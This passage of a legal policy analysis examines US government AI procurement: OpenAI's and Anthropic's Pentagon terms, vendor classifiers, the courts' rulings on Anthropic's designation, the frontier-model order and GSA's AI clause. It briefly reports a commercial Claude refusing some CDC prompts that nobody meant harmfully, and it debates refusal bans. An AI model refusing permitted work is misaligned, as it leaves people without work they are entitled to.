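If OpenAI learned of the query and considered it a breach, it would help OpenAI that the contract repeats the law. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the company generally couldn't sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain that the government had broken the agreement.

What it could do next depends on the type of contract, which OpenAI has not disclosed:

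- Under a **FAR contract**, the company would usually have to keep performing and bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it won, it would normally get money.
- Under an **OT**, that act doesn't apply, and the company has whatever dispute process it negotiated.
- If the model reached the military **through another contractor**, as Claude did through Palantir, the developer's rights may sit in a separate commercial agreement with that contractor.

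In all three cases the analyst has had the profiles for months or years before anyone rules on them.

A judge could in theory step in sooner, but the courts have shown little willingness to do so. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. That wasn't a contract claim, but a court would probably be just as reluctant to halt a particular military use at a vendor's request.

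The vendor could also terminate the agreement, which would stop future queries but would not affect the six profiles. Tillipman doubts that a vendor could terminate in a national security setting. She cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act makes this plausible. But the dependence was fairly short-lived, since most of the classified work had moved elsewhere about seven months later.

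Statutes, like contracts, are often enforced after the fact. A law against domestic surveillance would not, by itself, have stopped the analyst from pressing enter. But Congress can require approval in advance, as FISA does by requiring a court order for certain kinds of government surveillance, while a vendor can't create a court to review requests. Tillipman's argument about remedies is therefore strong when contracts are compared with a law like FISA, but considerably weaker if the alternative is a bare prohibition.

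### Blocking the query

The best counterexample to her thesis is a control that works before the harm occurs. OpenAI says it runs its model for the Pentagon only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the guardrails, classifiers and access controls around the model. The company can update the classifiers, and its security-cleared staff are involved in the deployment. A classifier could detect American phone numbers in the answer about the arms dealer and block it before the analyst saw it.

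Tillipman concedes that this "may be able to achieve what contract terms cannot". She also points out the irony that the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic for trying to constrain it, then signed with a company that might have more practical control. The California court's findings make the contrast sharper than it looked in March:

| | Anthropic's terms for the military | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
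|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Prohibited outright | Limited by reference to existing law and policy |
| Vendor's control after deployment | None; it cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Runs the model in the cloud and can update its classifiers |
| Vendor's view of how the military uses the model | Cannot see prompts | Says it can verify that its limits hold |

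Anthropic had the stronger wording but almost no means of enforcing it. Tillipman had described the company as wanting to keep the power to enforce its limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit".

OpenAI's approach becomes a problem when a classifier blocks a use the law allows. For example, a classifier can detect phone numbers in an analyst's search, but not whether the analyst has legal authority to look at them. If the Pentagon insists that the search is lawful, the contract's permission for all lawful purposes conflicts with OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack, and the public doesn't know which provision controls.

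Tillipman replies that the January memo suggests the Pentagon's answer. The memo's stated preference for models free from "usage policy constraints" can reasonably be read to cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. She adds that Altman told employees they do not get to make operational decisions, and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If the government only tolerates OpenAI's safety controls, it could later refuse to accept them.

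Later events have strengthened this reply. Constantin reported that, under a presidential memo from June, vendors need the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the military relies on. The rule might allow a classifier that was in place from the start, but it probably wouldn't let OpenAI update that classifier unilaterally.

Neither Tillipman nor the courts describe a case in which the stack blocked a lawful military request, which would be the best evidence that it works. Even a stack that worked perfectly would address only her point about enforcement. A company's engineers would still decide where the limits are, with less public scrutiny than a published contract term gets.

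### The case against a vendor veto

The government makes a democratic argument and an operational one. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Thayer (2026) put the democratic argument well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because those decisions belong to officials who answer to the public.

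Tillipman would agree with much of this, since she doesn't want companies to settle these questions either. But Thayer's argument leaves them to the executive branch, while Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer them. An official who decides alone in a classified programme what counts as lawful surveillance is only weakly accountable.

The operational concern is that a vendor's restrictions could hinder the military at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

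The evidence in the California case did not support the fear of a sudden shutdown, because Anthropic could not access a deployed model. The government's lawyers ended up arguing that the company might instead tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version before deployment. A milder form of the worry is still reasonable. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody had intended any harm.

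The worry that a vendor could disable its AI mid-operation applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI runs and updates a classifier that could block a request. Tillipman writes that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed this risk. That claim is hard to reconcile with her own account of the safety stack.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each designation went before a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of them on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms does not create such a risk. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment,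 and had denied it a hearing before acting. She set aside that designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority required no bad motive and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

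According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In response to the point about deployed models, the majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use systems "trapped in amber". It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

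Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning could also apply to a safety stack, since a classifier that blocks a lawful request "denies" a function of the product.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

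The rulings bear on Tillipman's claim that the bargaining is lopsided. They don't test her claims about interpretation and remedies, because neither court decided whether Anthropic's two restrictions bound the Pentagon or what would follow from a breach. In March she predicted that punishing a company for negotiating hard would lead other companies to accept whatever the government asked, and the D.C. Circuit has now upheld one such punishment. Lin's ruling protects a vendor from retaliation but still lets the Pentagon replace a vendor whose limits it dislikes.

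The D.C. Circuit's decision also complicates Tillipman's argument, because the government was relying on a statute. The Pentagon read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law broadly, and two judges agreed. If Congress wrote a surveillance law in equally loose terms, the Pentagon could interpret it much as it can interpret OpenAI's contract.

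## How purchasing terms become rules for AI companies

Tillipman thinks contracts are weak at restraining the government, but *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) calls them "highly effective at conscripting the market" that supplies it. The US government decides what to buy, as any customer does, but it also writes the purchasing rules and controls who may sell to it. She argues that these three powers together let it impose terms on AI companies that would otherwise require a licensing law.

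Her main example is an executive order President Trump signed in early June 2026 on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

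That disclaimer resulted from a dispute over the order. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice. Trump signed the order twelve days later, after cutting the access period from 90 days to 30. OpenAI then promised to take part, and Anthropic praised the order.

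Tillipman gives several reasons why companies would welcome an order that can't compel them. They get to help write the framework, and they can point to a working voluntary system when arguing against a mandatory one. They also want to sell more to the government, and had just watched it blacklist Anthropic. This pressure has limits. She noted in March that federal contracts are a small part of the leading AI companies' revenue, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Still, she argues that contractors will lobby and sue over terms but rarely stop selling to the government.

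### Three routes to a mandate

The most open route is a statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, even though the law doesn't regulate the commercial market. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain a separate federal version. Congress could pass a similar law for frontier models, though Tillipman thinks it may never do so.

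The executive branch can also act alone, turning a presidential order into OMB memos, FAR amendments and contract clauses. Tillipman cites two security programmes as precedents. FedRAMP began as OMB guidance to agencies on authorising cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon can now make a particular CMMC level a condition of a contract.

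These cases show that a voluntary federal framework can become a requirement, but not how often that happens, since Tillipman doesn't discuss any frameworks that stayed voluntary. They also ended in a statute and a published regulation, which are much closer to the public lawmaking she wants than a private deal is. Contractors also narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years.

Her third route needs no general rule. An agency can reward participation in the frontier-model review when it scores bids, or consider it when deciding whether a company is fit to hold a contract. Suppose two vendors offer an agency a tool that finds flaws in its software, and ten of the 100 points are for low security risk. Vendor A gets all ten because it has gone through the review, while Vendor B, which hasn't, gets four. If A earns 80 of the other 90 points and B earns 83, A wins by 90 points to 87.

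The review is voluntary, but B will probably take part before the next competition, and so will its rivals. Once all the usual bidders have gone through the review, the ten points no longer give any of them an advantage over the others. The agency can then make participation a pass/fail condition without losing any of those bidders, and the change affects only newcomers. Tillipman calls the scoring advantage a "discriminator" and the minimum condition a "floor".

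She gives no example of an agency that already scores participation this way, so the third route is still a prediction. It is plausible because few agencies can test a model's hacking abilities themselves, and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyber incident. The vendor and the buyer can both cite the fact that a model went through the process, though being "covered" isn't much of a selling point in itself, because it is a warning about what the model can do.

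### A threshold nobody can see

Tillipman accepts that the government must keep its test questions secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She objects that the standard and the reasons for a designation are also secret. The NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asked for a review, and the order gives the developer no right to see the assessment or to appeal. A losing bidder could challenge the scoring criteria in a solicitation, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them.

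She would give the public part of the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Under her plan, it would publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to do much of the testing, which would also avoid giving one institution early access to every powerful model. The NSA would add a confidential annex with what it knows about threats.

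This would let a vendor find out what a designation means and argue that the government got it wrong. Part of the secrecy problem would remain, since a model could still cross the line because of something in the annex. CAISI also lacks the money and legal authority for the job, which Tillipman says Congress would have to provide. The centre has also become less open. She cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told it to stop publishing on its assessments while the administration implemented the order.

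The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework contains the rules around the classified benchmark that had worried Tillipman in June, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

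Tillipman expected a link between safety commitments and sales, and there are some signs of one. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. This is evidence that companies see a connection, but not that any agency has made participation a condition of sale.

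### Accuracy and neutrality

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In memo M-26-04, OMB told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and get basic documentation from vendors.

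Trump argued that a model that bends facts to fit an ideology is unreliable. In the order, he cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. He also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but need not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The history of Section 508 suggests that this distinction between regulating and buying may not hold in practice, because a vendor that has to change its model for federal customers may find it cheaper to change it for everyone.

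The Energy Department turned the principles into a clause that binds subcontractors at every tier. Tillipman points out that the department's instructions make compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid. That word matters under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and penalties on those who knowingly make false claims for government money, but only if the falsehood was material to payment. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's own label doesn't settle whether a falsehood was material, though the label does help whoever is suing.

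The order covered only language models, but GSA's March draft applied the principles to all AI. The draft would also let GSA test products for "unsolicited ideological content" using its own benchmarks, with no obligation to disclose the tests or the data behind them. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had breached the principles, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

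Tillipman thinks agencies can legitimately demand accuracy, honesty about uncertainty and freedom from deliberately built-in bias. She objects to letting the government judge neutrality by tests it won't reveal, especially when it named its policy "Preventing Woke AI". Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks its chatbot why denial rates for disability claims differ between racial groups. Anyone can check the rates it quotes against the agency's records. But if it lists discrimination among the possible causes, one official may see a complete answer and another may see unsolicited ideology. The vendor can't know in advance how the government's test will score that answer.

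Tillipman proposes much the same remedy as for frontier models. The government can keep the individual questions confidential, but it should define its criteria and give vendors a process for fixing the problems it finds.

### From governance to control

Tillipman uses the March draft to distinguish governance from control. Governance protects the buyer's ability to see what a product does, test it, keep the buyer's own data separate and stop using the product, while control means dictating how the vendor builds and runs it. Her examples of control include the neutrality rule and the terms on refusals and foreign AI.

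The draft prohibited an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor did not have to retrain its model. GSA evidently meant to restrict the guardrails around a model, but a refusal may come from the guardrails or the training, and it can be hard to tell which. Many refusals also exist because the vendor doesn't trust the model on a subject. If a vendor removes the guardrail that stops a chatbot from giving medical advice, the chatbot may give confident but wrong advice, which could breach the clause's separate truthfulness requirement. The draft didn't settle who would bear the loss.

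Tillipman concedes that vendors block some topics only to protect their reputations, and removing those refusals would not reduce accuracy. GSA's draft ban did not distinguish them from refusals that help keep answers accurate. The draft also required vendors to report within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails and affected lawful use or performance, so a vendor might have had to report the changes it made to comply with the ban.

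GSA's draft turned OMB's preference for American AI products into a ban on foreign ones. It required contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Tillipman accepts that the government should know who controls its AI, but asks whether a model counts as American if a US company trained it on data processed overseas. Commercial AI products also commonly contain open-source components with contributors in many countries.

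GSA put the refusal ban in a part of the clause that could be revised, so an agency and a vendor could have negotiated it out of a particular order. They could not have negotiated away the neutrality rule, the foreign AI ban or the duties for upstream suppliers.

### A small firm built on Claude

Tillipman illustrates those upstream duties with a hypothetical company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Anthropic's model Claude. The company may have written little more than the interface, but under the March draft it would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance with the clause. She calls this a "David and Goliath problem", though she understands GSA's motive. A clause that bound only the seller would have missed the company with most of the control.

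Suppose the firm sells its tool to the benefits agency for $2 million over two years and sends an invoice every month. A caseworker uploads a medical file, and one of Anthropic's guardrails stops the tool from assessing it. The firm has breached the refusal ban, although it didn't design the guardrail and can't turn it off. The firm also doesn't know whether Claude contains a foreign component. It can ask Anthropic, but their only agreement may be standard commercial terms that give the firm no right to an answer.

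The firm has certified that it complies. An employee who has seen the refusals could sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the damages could reach $6 million, plus a penalty for each of the 24 invoices. Tillipman expects whistleblowers to sue the firm because it holds the contract, even though Anthropic controls the model.

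An honest mistake would be a defence, since the act covers only knowing falsehoods. But "knowing" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the firm vouched for another company without any means of checking it. The law firm Baker Botts gave a very similar example, in which a 200-person company sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The final version of the clause improves the firm's position. The firm has to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That would probably still include Anthropic, because Claude processes the caseworkers' files, but the firm can use Anthropic's written assurances and a record of its own checks to show that it complied. This evidence would also help show that it wasn't reckless. The firm is still responsible for implementing the clause and, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*,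 must report a material violation within 72 hours.

The firm could avoid much of this by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. The model's developer would then never handle government data. Will quoted Nvidia's argument over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA seems to have agreed.

### What GSA kept

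| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity; documents tied to the principles on request |
| Government tests | May cover "unsolicited ideological content" | May cover "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
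| Foreign AI | A ban that extends to components | Foreign-control terms, which contractors need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Upstream suppliers | Contractor answers for every provider | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, if it breached the principles | Up to 25% of the affected order, after termination for cause |

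GSA had already softened its position on foreign AI in June, when its second draft moved towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed that change and a narrower licence for the government. It is less clear what happened to the ban on refusals. In March the ban was part of the broader licence, which covered "any lawful Government purpose", but Will's account of the final terms doesn't mention it. The clause still overrides any vendor policy or restriction that conflicts with it.

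Tillipman got most of what she wanted on the neutrality rule. She said "Hallelujah" in October because the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had nearly disappeared. She told Will that the change showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". GSA could not drop the requirement completely while the executive order remained in force.

The retained tests are still a concern. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose content they disliked. The power to suspend a model at any time adds to that worry, because the earlier drafts tied suspension to a performance problem the vendor could fix.

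### The case for strong defaults

According to Tillipman, the best defence of GSA's March draft is that most agencies lack the technical and legal skill to negotiate AI terms contract by contract, so a strong standard clause may be the only protection they get. She argues that the government should instead build that expertise and keep a shorter clause covering data use, testing, disclosure, portability, supply chains and incident reports.

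Building expertise takes years, and agencies are buying chatbots now, so the defence is persuasive for data and exit rights. It works badly for terms on refusals and neutrality, which demand more expertise from the buyer. An agency that can't evaluate a model also can't tell whether a guardrail prevents errors or only embarrassment, and it is poorly placed to judge a test for ideology.

Strong defaults also affect which companies can sell to the government. Tillipman expects large companies with government divisions to absorb the cost or negotiate, and smaller ones to struggle. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, raised the same concern about the June draft in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026).

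### Rubenstein's more hopeful view

In 2022, David Rubenstein, a constitutional law scholar at Washburn University, argued for using procurement to set AI policy. In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, he wrote that AI systems contain value judgements, and that a government that buys them carelessly adopts its vendors' policies without noticing. He argued that procurement could be "a policymaking space" in which officials examine those judgements before buying.

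He proposed changes at each stage of a purchase. While planning, agencies would have a legal duty to assess the system's risks. He admitted that this would slow them down, but thought that was partly its purpose. They would then ask bidders how they had dealt with those risks, for example whether outsiders could audit the system. When choosing a winner, they could require compliance with standards from a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or include ethical criteria when checking whether a company is fit to hold a contract. He was less confident about what agencies could do after awarding the contract, because a buyer of off-the-shelf AI gets limited data rights.

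Some of these tools worry Tillipman. A standard that every winning bidder must meet is a floor, and fitness checks are part of her third route. But the two scholars disagree less than this suggests. Rubenstein wanted public standards, and Tillipman would put CAISI, which is part of NIST, in charge of them. His main aim was also to make the government's own use of AI fair and explainable, while she describes how the government imposes its preferences on companies.

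The order on "woke AI", issued three years after Rubenstein wrote, shows the main risk in his proposal. If one administration can use scoring criteria to reward explainable models, the next can use them to punish models it considers ideological, both without a vote in Congress. A statutory duty to assess risks would be harder to undo than the criteria agencies choose for individual purchases, because a president can't withdraw a statute the way OMB withdrew M-24-18.
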